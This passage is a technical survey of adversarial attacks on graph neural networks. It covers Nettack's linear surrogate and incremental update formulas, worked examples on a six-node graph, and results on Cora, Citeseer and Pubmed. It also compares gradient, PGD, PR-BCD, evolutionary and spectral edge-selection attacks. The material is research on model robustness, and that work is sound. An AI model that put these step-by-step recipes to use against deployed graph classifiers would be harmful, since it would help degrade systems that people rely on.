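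Step 3 distinguishes Nettack from attacks that follow gradients. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an entry of the adjacency matrix, but adding an edge changes the entry from 0 to 1. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual changes in the loss, the two often differed, in some examples even in sign.

### Updating the target's row of weights

Write $\tilde{d}_i = d_i + 1$ for a node's degree including its edge to itself. Multiplying out $\hat{A}^2$ gives

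$$[\hat{A}^2]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}} \sum_k \frac{\tilde{a}_{uk}\,\tilde{a}_{kv}}{\tilde{d}_k},$$

where $\tilde{a}$ stands for an entry of $A + I$. The sum, $S_{uv}$ for short, runs over all two-step routes from $u$ to $v$. A route through the middle node $k$ counts $1/\tilde{d}_k$, so routes through nodes with many links count for little. A step may also use a node's edge to itself, which is how direct neighbours get their weight.

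Suppose the attacker adds or deletes the edge between $m$ and $n$. These are the only nodes whose degrees change, and any route that uses the edge has one of them in the middle. All other routes keep their values, so the update only has to correct the routes through $m$ and $n$:

$$S'_{uv} = S_{uv} + \sum_{k \in \{m,n\}} \left( \frac{\tilde{a}'_{uk}\,\tilde{a}'_{kv}}{\tilde{d}'_k} - \frac{\tilde{a}_{uk}\,\tilde{a}_{kv}}{\tilde{d}_k} \right), \qquad [\hat{A}'^2]_{uv} = \frac{S'_{uv}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}'_u \tilde{d}'_v}}.$$

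A prime marks a value after the change. In the brackets, the first fraction is the contribution of the route through $k$ after the change, and the second is its contribution before. The final division normalises using the new degrees. Zügner and colleagues prove an equivalent formula that separately lists the routes that use a node's edge to itself.

The update becomes simpler when the attacker links the target $t$ to a new neighbour $w$. If $a$ is an entry of $A$ itself, then for any node $v$ other than $t$ and $w$,

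$$[\hat{A}'^2]_{tv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(\tilde{d}_t+1)\,\tilde{d}_v}} \left( S_{tv} - a_{tv}\left(\frac{1}{\tilde{d}_t} - \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_t+1}\right) + \frac{a_{wv}}{\tilde{d}_w+1} \right).$$

The target's old neighbours lose weight because its degree has risen, and every neighbour of $w$ gains a path to the target through $w$. For $w$, the middle term becomes $+\frac{1}{\tilde{d}_t+1}$ and the last becomes $\frac{1}{\tilde{d}_w+1}$.

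The time it takes to update an entry doesn't depend on the size of the graph, since the formula uses only the old entry, the degrees of at most four nodes and the links between them. Few entries also need updating, because the target's row is zero for every node more than two steps away. A new edge can therefore change only the entries for nodes in the target's two-hop neighbourhood, including those the edge brings into it.

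In Cora-ML, a paper with three neighbours of average degree has about 18 nodes within two steps, including itself, and a new neighbour adds about seven more. Scoring all 2,806 candidates this way therefore takes roughly 70,000 updates per round. A naive program would instead recompute all 7.9 million entries of $\hat{A}^2$ for every candidate.

The stated running time of the whole algorithm is

$$O\big(\Delta \cdot |\mathcal{A}| \cdot (N \cdot \mathit{th} + D)\big),$$

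where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacker nodes, $N$ the number of nodes, $\mathit{th}$ the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood and $D$ the number of features. For a direct attack with edges only, this reduces to $\Delta \cdot N \cdot \mathit{th}$. Fang and colleagues measured an average of 0.88 seconds per attack on a version of Cora with 2,485 nodes and 30.9 seconds on Pubmed, another citation network, with 19,717. Pubmed has eight times as many nodes but took 35 times as long, so the number of nodes alone doesn't explain the difference.

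The shortcut depends on the two-hop limit, so it isn't available for a graph transformer, in which every node can influence the target.

### Choosing edges on the six-node graph

In the example graph, the feature $x_v$ serves as the evidence for class A, and class B always has score zero. Node 1 is the target, and its clean score is 0.498. The table shows how its weights change when the attacker adds the edge 1-5:

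| Node | Evidence | Sum over routes, before | Change | Sum over routes, after | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11/12 | +1/6 | 13/12 | 0.306 | 0.271 |
| 2 | +1 | 11/12 | −1/12 | 10/12 | 0.306 | 0.241 |
| 3 | +1 | 11/12 | −1/12 | 10/12 | 0.265 | 0.208 |
| 4 | −1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | 1/2 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | +1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | +1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.072 |

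The combined weight of nodes 2 and 3 falls from 0.570 to 0.449, while the combined weight of nodes 4, 5 and 6 rises from 0.072 to 0.322. The new score is the difference, 0.127. The added edge brings in evidence from three nodes because nodes 4 and 6 are neighbours of node 5.

Nettack calculates this for each candidate edge. In the first round, adding 1-4 would lower the score to 0.227, and adding 1-5 or 1-6 would lower it to 0.127. Edges 1-5 and 1-6 tie because nodes 5 and 6 have the same surroundings, so suppose Nettack takes 1-5. In the second round, 1-4 would lower the score to −0.019 and 1-6 would lower it to −0.103. Nettack takes 1-6, and the surrogate now assigns node 1 to class B. Here the greedy choices are also the best possible pair.

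All three candidates have the same feature, so the difference between them comes entirely from their links. Node 4 is the weaker choice for two reasons:

- **It has a neighbour in class A.** The edge 1-4 creates the route 1-4-3, which adds 0.05 to the weight of node 3 and so supports the correct class.
- **It has a higher degree.** Routes through node 4 count 1/5 after the edge is added, whereas routes through node 5 would count 1/4. Largely because of this, the class B nodes end up with a combined weight of 0.272 instead of 0.322.

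Each reason accounts for about half of the gap between 0.227 and 0.127.

The same formula explains why an influencer attack is weaker. A direct edge to node 5 puts node 5 one step from the target and node 5's neighbours two steps away, which is close enough to affect the score. If the attacker adds 2-5 instead, node 5 is two steps away and node 6 is still too far away to affect the score, so the score falls only to 0.337.

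### Why low-degree nodes of another class are attractive

Suppose a target of degree 2 has no evidence of its own, like node 1, and the attacker can connect it to a node of degree 1 or one of degree 10. Both candidates belong to class B, have evidence of −1, and share no neighbours with the target. Their neighbours have five links each. The new neighbour's own evidence gets a weight of 0.168 if its degree is 1 and 0.048 if it is 10.

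The degree-10 node's neighbours make up most of this difference if they are all in class B. In total, the new routes lower the target's score by 0.236 with the degree-1 node and by 0.218 with the degree-10 node. If two of the ten neighbours belong to class A, the reduction with the degree-10 node falls to 0.150.

In the surrogate, a neighbourhood entirely in another class therefore matters at least as much as a low degree. The two often go together. If each neighbour independently has an 80% chance of sharing a node's class, all of a node's neighbours share its class 80% of the time when its degree is 1, but only 11% of the time when its degree is 10.

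A low degree can even be a disadvantage. The new edge also creates a path from the target to its new neighbour and back, which returns some weight to the target's own evidence, and more if the neighbour has few links. If the target's own evidence is +1, an edge to the degree-1 node lowers the score by 0.153, and an edge to the degree-10 node with a uniform neighbourhood lowers it by 0.197. Nettack evaluates the exact loss, so it accounts for this without a rule about degrees.

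Attacks on real graphs favour low-degree nodes. Fang and colleagues examined the edges chosen by two of their own attacks. Like Nettack, both rank edges by their effect on the target, but they shortlist the candidates first. The new neighbours chosen by the simpler attack had an average degree of 1.66 on Cora, compared with 4.08 for all nodes, and 1.15 on Pubmed, compared with 4.50. None of them belonged to the target's class. The low degrees are partly due to the shortlist formula, which divides by the square root of a term that grows with the candidate's degree.

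### The 2018 experiments

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on the citation networks Cora-ML and Citeseer and on PolBlogs, a network of US political blogs. They used the largest connected part of each graph. Citeseer has 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges, while PolBlogs is much denser, with 1,222 nodes and 16,714 edges.

The Nettack paper repeated each experiment with five random splits of the data. The targets in each split were 40 test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the largest margin, the 10 with the smallest and 20 chosen at random. Nettack could add edges, delete edges and change features, within a budget of the target's degree plus two. After each attack, the victim was trained from scratch on the changed graph, so these are poisoning results.

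The comparison included two simpler direct attacks. One changed entries according to the gradient, and the other linked the target to random nodes of other classes. The influencer version of Nettack worked through five random neighbours of the target. Besides the GCN, the victims were CLN (Column Network), another graph convolutional model, and DeepWalk, which learns a vector for each node from random walks and ignores features. The table gives the share of targets that the victim still classified correctly:

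| Attack | GCN, Cora | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PolBlogs | CLN, Cora | DeepWalk, Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Random nodes of other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

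The clean values for CLN and DeepWalk in Zügner and colleagues' paper are swapped relative to their conference poster. The table follows the poster because the paper's values would imply that the influencer attack raised DeepWalk's accuracy on PolBlogs from 0.63 to 0.91, which is implausible.

The 0.90 in the first row is the share of the 40 selected nodes that a separately trained GCN also classified correctly, not the GCN's accuracy on the whole test set.

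The choice of edges matters a lot on Cora, where the random attack left 61% of the targets correctly classified, compared with 1% for Nettack. The random attack was much more effective on PolBlogs, where it even beat the gradient attack. This is probably because PolBlogs has only two classes, so every random edge supports the same wrong class, whereas random edges on Cora split their support among six wrong classes.

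The comparison with the random attack doesn't isolate the effect of edge selection, because Nettack could change features as well as edges. On the surrogate model, changing edges had a larger effect than changing features, and changing both had the largest, with about three changes needed for a misclassification. The DeepWalk column comes closer to an edge-only test because Nettack changed no features there, and accuracy still fell from 0.84 to 0.02.

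Fang and colleagues later tested Nettack in an evasion setting, where it could change only edges and had a smaller budget, equal to the target's degree. They targeted 1,000 random test nodes in each dataset. The attack succeeded against a GCN for 90% of the targets on Cora, 83% on Citeseer and 97% on Pubmed. Nettack therefore works well without feature changes or retraining, although these tests still allowed edge deletions.

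Studies disagree on whether poisoning is harder than evasion. Zügner and colleagues considered it harder in general, because the victim can adapt to the changed graph. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, found the opposite when they retested seven attacks. With a single change, Nettack caused misclassification in 27.8% of evasion tests and 32.5% of poisoning tests, averaged over three homophilous graphs and four undefended victims. Retraining alone may explain some of the gap, because the first model classified all the targets correctly, but some only barely, and a newly trained model would misclassify a few of those even on the clean graph.

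### Results by degree and with partial knowledge

Zügner and colleagues also grouped the targets by degree:

| Degree of the target | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–100 | Over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the clean graph | 0.878 | 0.823 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct after Nettack | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.05 |

High-degree targets look almost as vulnerable as the others, but the budget grew with the degree, so a target with 100 neighbours faced 102 changes. When Ngo and colleagues used fixed budgets of one to five changes, attacks on the nodes with the highest degrees succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even though the models had no defence.

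Ngo and colleagues also criticise choosing 40 targets partly by margin and partly at random, a method many later papers copied. On small, sparse graphs, such a sample contains few high-degree nodes, so it makes attacks look stronger than they would be on networks where most nodes have many links. They instead sample 50 targets per run, including the 10 highest-degree and 10 lowest-degree nodes.

The surrogate also explains why, in the test with partial knowledge, the nearest 10% of Cora was enough for a damaging direct attack. The target's current score depends only on nodes within two steps, so a small part of the graph is usually enough to calculate it. But an attacker who knows only that part has fewer new neighbours to choose from. In a homophilous graph, nodes near the target mostly belong to its class, and many of the best new neighbours are further away. This fits the finding that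 an attacker who knew the whole graph needed the fewest changes.

### Where the linear surrogate fails

Nettack calculates the loss exactly, but only for the surrogate. Restoring the ReLU in the six-node example shows how far the victim's scores can differ from the surrogate's. If both weights stay at 1, the clean score of node 1 is still 0.498, because nodes 1, 2 and 3 all have positive values after the first layer. Adding 1-5 and 1-6 lowers the surrogate's score to −0.103, but the score with the ReLU only falls to 0.232, so the attack fails. The ReLU sets the negative first-layer values of nodes 5 and 6 to zero, so their evidence for class B never reaches node 1.

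This case is extreme because the network has only one hidden unit. Adding a second unit with both signs reversed would let the evidence for class B through and make the network behave exactly like the surrogate. Trained GCNs have many hidden units that respond to different classes, so the surrogate usually approximates them much better than it does this network.

Fang and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much accuracy the attacker loses. The models they attacked included SGC (simplified graph convolution), which has the same linear form as Nettack's surrogate, and GAT (graph attention network), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On Cora, Nettack succeeded for 92.8% of the targets against SGC, 90.4% against the GCN and 73.9% against GAT. The order was the same on Citeseer and Pubmed. The ReLU thus makes little difference, but learned neighbour weights lower the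 success rate more, because the attack relies on weights computed from node degrees.

In tests by Ngo and colleagues, a competing attack also did better when its surrogate more closely matched the victim. PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack with a GCN surrogate, beat Nettack in 10 of 15 evasion settings against GCNs but lost its advantage against other architectures. With budgets of two to five changes, Nettack was the best attack in 36 of 48 evasion settings across all four victims.

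Nettack did far worse on graphs in which linked nodes usually belong to different classes. On two such graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, changing a single edge succeeded against a GCN in only 1.9% and 3.1% of evasion tests. A naive baseline that selects nodes by degree and features reached 24.9% and 21.9%, although its results varied widely between runs, and the best gradient attack on each graph exceeded 60%. Nettack's linear surrogate may not be the main cause, because SGA, another gradient-based attack, reached 52.0% and 45.5% with the same kind of surrogate in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

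### Where the greedy choice fails

Even with a perfect surrogate, choosing the best edge in each round may not give the best set of edges. One cause is that the loss takes a maximum over the wrong classes, so it depends only on the strongest one. Suppose class B trails the correct class by 0.5 and class C trails it by 0.8. Each edge to a class B node gains 0.2 for B, and each edge to a class C node gains 0.45 for C. For simplicity, assume the gains add up.

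With a budget of two edges, Nettack first picks an edge to class B because it cuts the correct class's lead to 0.30, while an edge to class C would cut it only to 0.35. In the second round, another edge to B reduces the lead to 0.10, while an edge to C would leave B as the closest rival, still 0.30 behind. Nettack picks B again and the attack fails, although two edges to C would have put C ahead of the correct class by 0.1.

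Fang and colleagues tested a search that is less short-sighted. Their method NMAB keeps the ten best sets of edges found so far and tries to extend each of them with the edges that work best individually. A simpler version, NMA, adds the best edge in each round, like Nettack. Both use a GCN as the surrogate, so comparing them isolates the effect of looking at more than one set, apart from a difference in the size of the shortlist. The success rates on Cora were:

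| Victim | Nettack | NMA (one set) | NMAB (ten sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.4% | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| SGC | 92.8% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| GAT | 73.9% | 60.8% | 65.8% |

Keeping ten sets raised the success rate by three to five points. Nettack still did better against SGC and GAT, so on this dataset the choice of surrogate mattered at least as much as the search. Fang and colleagues also listed the best sets of shortlisted edges for one Cora target. The best pair contained the best single edge, and the best set of three contained the best pair, so a greedy search would find both sets.

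Graph size is a more practical limit. Nettack rescores every possible new neighbour in each round, which takes a lot of computation when there are many nodes and large two-hop neighbourhoods. Ngo and colleagues gave each attack up to 120 hours on OGB-Arxiv, a citation network with 169,343 papers. Nettack was one of four attacks, out of seven, that did not finish.

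## How gradient-based and search-based attacks pick edges

Nettack scores every possible new neighbour of the target separately, which takes too long on a graph the size of OGB-Arxiv. A gradient-based attack scores them all at once. The attacker runs the model on the current graph, computes a loss that rises as the prediction gets worse, and backpropagates to find how fast the loss changes with each entry of the adjacency matrix. This works for any network whose output varies smoothly with the edge weights, so a white-box attacker can use the victim model itself instead of a linear surrogate.

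### Greedy gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from work on images, where it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. An edge is either present or absent, so the graph version changes whole edges, starting with those that have the largest gradients. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, write out the rule for a closely related method, the fast gradient attack (FGA). It estimates the effect of changing the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ as

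$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij},$$

where $\Delta A_{ij}$ is 1 for an addition and −1 for a deletion. The attacker makes the change with the largest estimated gain, recomputes the gradient on the new graph and repeats this until the budget is spent.

To add edges at a single target, the attacker compares only the gradients for the nodes in $C_t$, which have no edge to the target yet. Adding five edges then takes five forward and backward passes through the model.

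### What the gradient misses

Zügner and colleagues observed that gradients often give poor estimates of a whole edge's effect. In the six-node graph, the gradient at an edge weight of 0 predicts that adding edge 1-4 will lower the margin by 0.406 and adding edge 1-5 will lower it by 0.582. The actual reductions are 0.271 and 0.371. The estimates are about 50% too high because the gradient is calculated with the old degrees, but adding an edge raises the degrees of both its ends, which shrinks the weight of every route through them. The estimates still rank the two edges correctly.

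The ranking can also be wrong. Take the earlier comparison of two class B nodes, one of degree 1 and one of degree 10, as new neighbours for a target whose own evidence is +1. If their neighbours are all in class B too, the new routes reduce the target's score as follows:

| New neighbour | Reduction predicted by the gradient | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 0.458 | 0.153 |
| Degree 10 | 0.288 | 0.197 |

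The gradient ranks the degree-1 node higher, although the other node is the better choice. One reason is that an extra edge changes the normalisation of a degree-1 node much more. The other is that the route from the target to its new neighbour and back returns weight to the target's own evidence. This route uses the new edge twice, so at edge weight $p$ its contribution is proportional to $p^2$. The slope of $p^2$ is zero at $p=0$, so the gradient there does not include this contribution.

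Edges can also interact. Akhondzadeh and colleagues plot a case in which two edge changes each lower the loss alone but raise it together. FGA recomputes the gradient after every addition, so it accounts for edges already added but not for later ones. Dang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used FGA to distort a model's confidence without changing the predicted class. The greedy choice often got stuck, so they replaced it with a beam search, which keeps several sets of edges, as NMAB does.

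The errors seem to do the attacker little harm on the first edge. When Ngo and colleagues allowed a single change against a GCN at test time, FGA succeeded for 27.9% of the targets on Cora and 25.5% on Citeseer. Nettack, which calculates the exact effect of each change on its surrogate, reached 29.6% and 28.1%. Both attacks used surrogates, so the comparison doesn't show how well FGA would do with the victim's own gradients.

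### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) waits until the end of the attack to choose edges. It gives each candidate edge a number $p_w$ between 0 and 1, which is the edge's weight during the attack and the probability of adding it at the end. For additions at one target, only the nodes in $C_t$ get a $p_w$, and the entries $A_{tw}$ and $A_{wt}$ both equal $p_w$.

1. Set every $p_w$ to 0.
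2. Run the model on the weighted graph and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every $p_w$.
3. Multiply the gradient by a step size and add it to the current values.
4. Project the result onto the budget. This means finding the closest set of values that all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most $\Delta$. If clipping the values to this range leaves the sum too high, subtract the same number $\mu$ from all of them before clipping, and find the $\mu$ that brings the sum down to $\Delta$ by repeatedly halving an interval.
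5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Draw several graphs at random, adding each edge with probability $p_w$, and discard those with more than $\Delta$ new edges.
7. Run the model on the remaining graphs and keep the one with the highest loss.

In the six-node graph with a budget of one edge, let the loss be the negative margin and the step size 1. After the first step, the values for nodes 4, 5 and 6 are 0.406, 0.582 and 0.582, which add up to 1.57. The projection subtracts 0.19 from each and leaves 0.216, 0.392 and 0.392. Further steps move weight from node 4 to nodes 5 and 6 until they have 0.5 each.

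At that point the margin is 0.095, lower than the 0.127 that the best single edge achieves, but the attacker can't add two half edges. Of the graphs drawn in step 6, a quarter contain no new edge, half contain one, and a quarter contain both and exceed the budget. The best permitted draw has a margin of 0.127. The relaxed attack therefore looks stronger than the real one, so an attacker should always report the loss after sampling. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) recommends monitoring the gap between the loss before and after sampling.

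PGD needs a model that accepts fractional edges. A GCN accepts them because it computes a node's degree by adding up edge weights. The encodings of graph transformers often need their own continuous relaxation.

### Optimising random blocks of edges

In an attack on the whole graph, PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes, or 3.9 million numbers for Cora-ML and 194 million for Pubmed. Geisler and colleagues say such an attack on Pubmed needs about 20 GB of memory. They extrapolate that it would need roughly an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for Papers100M, a citation graph with 111 million nodes.

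PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) works on a random block of $b$ candidate edges at a time and treats all others as zero. In each round it takes a gradient step on the block and projects the result onto the budget. It then keeps the edges with positive values and replaces the rest with new random candidates. If more than half of the block is positive, it also drops the lowest positive values so that at least half of the block is new. After a set number of rounds it stops replacing edges, fine-tunes the remaining values with smaller and smaller steps, and samples a graph from the round with the highest loss.

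On a large graph, PR-BCD never evaluates most of the possible edges. Geisler and colleagues found that a wide range of block sizes worked about as well as full PGD on small graphs. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, although extra rounds could make up for a small block. On OGB-Arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes, training a model and attacking the whole graph took less than two minutes in total.

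Blocks matter much less when the attacker adds edges at only one target. A Cora-ML paper with three neighbours has only 2,806 candidates, so a block of that size includes all of them and PR-BCD becomes ordinary PGD. On Papers100M, a single target has about 111 million candidates, so the attacker needs blocks again.

The greedy variant, GR-BCD, also draws random blocks but changes whole edges. In each round it flips the edges with the largest gradients in the block, flipping enough to use up the budget by the last round. It needs no projection or sampling because the graph never contains fractional edges. When 10% of the edges in Cora-ML were changed, a GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 62.2% with GR-BCD, 64.5% with PR-BCD, 64.1% with greedy FGSM and 66.2% with full PGD. The more elaborate optimisation in PR-BCD and PGD therefore brought no advantage here, even though the greedy attacks rely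 on the slope at zero.

For Papers100M, the victim was PPRGo, a network that weights other nodes by their personalised PageRank, the probability that a random walk with restarts at the target ends there. These weights depend on the whole graph, and every edge added at the target changes them. Geisler and colleagues update only the target's weights. On a directed graph, changing one node's outgoing links changes only one row of the matrix behind PageRank, so the Sherman-Morrison formula can give the target's new weights exactly. The formula is differentiable, so gradients pass through the update. With a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, the attack succeeded for around 90% of the targets.

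### Limits for each node

The projection in PR-BCD caps only the total number of changes. LR-BCD, by Gosch and colleagues, also caps the changes at each node $i$ at $\Delta_i$. An exact projection onto all the limits together is hard to compute, so LR-BCD uses a greedy one. It goes through the edges in the block from highest to lowest value and accepts each one that fits within the total budget and the budgets of both its endpoints. At the end of the attack, it makes the same pass with whole edges. This final pass replaces PR-BCD's random sampling and guarantees that the final graph stays within every limit.

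The limits cost the attacker more when the total budget is large. On Cora-ML, where each node could change by at most half its degree, the accuracy of a GCN was:

| Attack | No attack | Budget of 10% | Budget of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD (total budget only) | 82.5% | 57.4% | 38.0% |
| LR-BCD (also limits per node) | 82.5% | 59.2% | 48.5% |

LR-BCD is of little use for adding edges to a single target. Each candidate edge joins the target to a different node, and that node's limit either permits the edge or rules it out from the start. The attacker can remove from $C_t$ the nodes that may not gain an edge, lower $\Delta$ to the target's own limit if that is smaller, and run PR-BCD as usual.

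### Choosing the loss

All of these attacks need a loss to maximise. The most common ones are:

- **Cross-entropy** is $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct class. Models usually minimise it during training.
- **The margin loss** is the negative margin, $-m$.
- **The Carlini-Wagner loss** is $\min(-m, 0)$, so it stops rising once the node is misclassified.
- **Masked cross-entropy** is the average cross-entropy over the nodes that the model still classifies correctly.
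- **The tanh margin** is $\tanh(-m)$, which levels off when the margin is far from zero in either direction.

For a single target and two classes, the choice of loss hardly matters to a greedy attack. Cross-entropy in this case equals $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so it rises whenever the margin falls. The margin loss and the tanh margin do too, so all three rank the candidate edges in the same order. PGD, however, also depends on the size of the gradient. The margin loss always has a slope of 1, but at a margin of 5 the slope of the tanh margin is only about 0.0002, so PGD would hardly move unless the attacker rescaled the step.

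With more than two classes, cross-entropy weights every wrong class by its probability, whereas the margin loss depends only on the strongest. This can help the attacker, as in the earlier example where Nettack fails by picking two edges to class B. There, the correct class leads B by 0.5 and C by 0.8, and an edge gains 0.2 for B or 0.45 for C. The model gives B a probability of 0.30 and C a probability of 0.22, so under cross-entropy an edge to C is worth about $0.22 \times 0.45 = 0.10$ and an edge to B $0.30 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. The attacker picks C both times and succeeds. In other cases, cross-entropy can lead the attacker to add edges that support a class too far behind to win. Geisler and colleagues consider cross-entropy often sufficient for attacking a single node.

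An attack on the whole graph must also decide which nodes deserve the budget. The slope of the loss shows how much an attack gains by lowering a node's margin slightly. With two classes, the slopes are:

| Loss | Margin 5 | Margin 1 | Margin −1 | Margin −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Margin loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
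| Tanh margin | 0.0002 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.0002 |

An attack that uses cross-entropy as its loss focuses most on nodes that the model already misclassifies. On Pubmed, Geisler and colleagues found that such an attack used much of its budget on these nodes, and that the loss could rise while accuracy stayed the same. An attack that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss avoids this problem, but it may waste edges on nodes that the model classifies with high confidence and never flip them.

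Masked cross-entropy concentrates on correctly classified nodes close to the decision boundary. With greedy FGSM, it lowered accuracy on Pubmed about twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy did. It hardly helped with PGD, because a misclassified node no longer contributes to the gradient. The projection then reduces the weights of the edges that flipped the node, and it flips back. The tanh margin still rewards pushing such a node a little further past the boundary, so Geisler and colleagues use it for PGD and PR-BCD and keep masked cross-entropy for greedy attacks.

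### PR-BCD compared with Nettack

In 2021, Geisler and colleagues compared PR-BCD and Nettack by attacking 40 Cora-ML nodes one at a time, choosing the nodes in the same way as the original Nettack experiments. Their plots show the margins after the attack instead of success rates. They describe PR-BCD as slightly stronger for every architecture and budget, and attribute this to Nettack's linear surrogate.

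They did report success rates for a comparison with SGA. This attack uses the same kind of linear surrogate as Nettack but considers only a small subgraph around the target. The budget is a share of the target's degree, and the attacks happen at test time:

| Victim and graph | Attack | 25% of degree | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora-ML | PR-BCD | 38% | 65% | 96% |
| GCN, Cora-ML | SGA | 36% | 51% | 82% |
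| SGC, Cora-ML | PR-BCD | 45% | 57% | 97% |
| SGC, Cora-ML | SGA | 37% | 43% | 95% |
| GCN, OGB-Arxiv | PR-BCD | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| GCN, OGB-Arxiv | SGA | 58% | 90% | 98% |

The surrogate explains only part of the difference. At the full budget, PR-BCD's lead over SGA on Cora-ML shrinks from 14 points against the GCN to 2 points against SGC, which has the same linear form as SGA's surrogate. At half the budget, the lead is 14 points against both. SGA's restriction to a subgraph probably contributes to that lead, because it excludes many of the best new neighbours.

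Ngo and colleagues found that, with a single change against a GCN, PR-BCD succeeded for 32.1% of the targets on Cora and 34.5% on Citeseer, compared with 29.6% and 28.1% for Nettack. But PR-BCD used a GCN surrogate in these tests and, as mentioned earlier, lost its advantage against other architectures. The evidence for PR-BCD is therefore strongest when the attacker can compute gradients through the victim model itself.

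### Evolutionary search

EvA, the evolutionary attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, doesn't need gradients. It runs the model on complete candidate graphs, so it measures the joint effect of all the added edges. For additions at one target, the search works as follows.

1. Create a population of random candidates. Each candidate is a list of up to $\Delta$ nodes from $C_t$ to link to the target.
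2. Run the model on the graph that each candidate produces and calculate the loss.
3. Keep the best candidates. To choose parents for new ones, repeatedly pick a few candidates at random and take the best of them.
4. Combine two parents by taking the first part of one list and the rest of the other.
5. Replace some entries of the new lists with random nodes.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of generations.

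The original version flips edges, so it also deletes existing ones. Drawing nodes only from $C_t$ rules this out.

When EvA attacks a whole graph, much of its strength comes from using accuracy itself as the objective, which gradient attacks can't do. On Cora-ML with a 5% budget, a basic version of the search left the model with 78.9% accuracy when the objective was cross-entropy and 54.0% when it was accuracy. For a single target, EvA uses the tanh margin instead, because accuracy is 1 for every set of edges that fails and so doesn't distinguish the sets that came close. The plain margin should work equally well, since the search only compares candidates and both losses rank them in the same order.

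Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked one node at a time on Cora-ML, raising the budget from one edge change up to ten until the prediction changed. PR-BCD did better with one change and EvA with two or more. With ten changes, PR-BCD still failed to flip 16 of the nodes, while EvA failed on 2. These results fit the idea that gradients misjudge combinations of edges. An attacker with a budget of one can easily avoid EvA's weakness by trying all of the roughly 2,800 possible edges.

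EvA needs the graph and the model's scores but not its weights. It also works on models without usable gradients, including a transformer that recomputes its encodings for every candidate graph. However, it requires many model runs, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic for some attackers. A white-box attacker with a copy of the model can run it as often as their hardware allows. In tests on Pubmed, EvA kept improving with larger populations and more generations, whereas PR-BCD gained little from more steps or from increasing its block size from 500 to 4 million.

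### Spectral edge scoring

Attackers can also avoid gradients by scoring edges on the graph's structure. *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (2021) chooses edges that disturb the graph's spectrum, the eigenvalues of its Laplacian. *SEA* (spectral edge attacks; Wang, 2025) compares the graph with the victim model's internal representation of it, and adds edges in four steps.

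1. Take each node's vector from the model's hidden layer and build a second graph that links each node to the 20 nodes with the most similar vectors.
2. Compute the Laplacians $L_X$ of the original graph and $L_Y$ of the second graph, and find the 16 largest eigenvalues of $L_Y^+ L_X$ with their eigenvectors, where $L_Y^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $L_Y$. These eigenvectors vary a lot along the edges of the original graph but little between nodes that the model represents similarly.
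3. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. Every node now has 16 coordinates, and the score of a possible edge is the squared distance between its two ends.
4. For each correctly classified test node, find the highest-scoring new neighbour from another class. Add the best of these edges until the budget is spent.

This attack is white-box because it needs the hidden layer, and it also uses the true labels. Wang tested it on a GCN trained on Citeseer. Adding 227 edges lowered the accuracy from 70.0% to 67.7%, and adding 682, one for each correctly classified test node, lowered it to 66.7%.

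That is a net loss of about 33 correct predictions out of 1,000. The effect is small for 682 edges, which equal 15% of the edges in the graph. The drop may also be overstated, because 682 correct nodes out of the 1,000 in the standard test set would be an accuracy of 68.2%, not 70.0%. Wang compares SEA's deletions with random deletions but reports no such comparison for additions. The Nettack experiments showed that random edges to other classes can also do considerable damage, so it is unclear whether the spectral score helps.

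SEA adds at most one edge per target and reports only overall accuracy, so it does not test single targets in the usual sense. An attacker could use SEA's score to rank several new neighbours for one node, but the score contains no information about that node's margin.

### Eigenvector alignment

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) connects new nodes to the graph instead of adding edges between existing ones. It tries to maximise the sum of squared changes in the model's outputs for all existing nodes, $\|Z_p - Z\|_F^2$, where $Z$ holds these outputs before the attack and $Z_p$ holds them afterwards.

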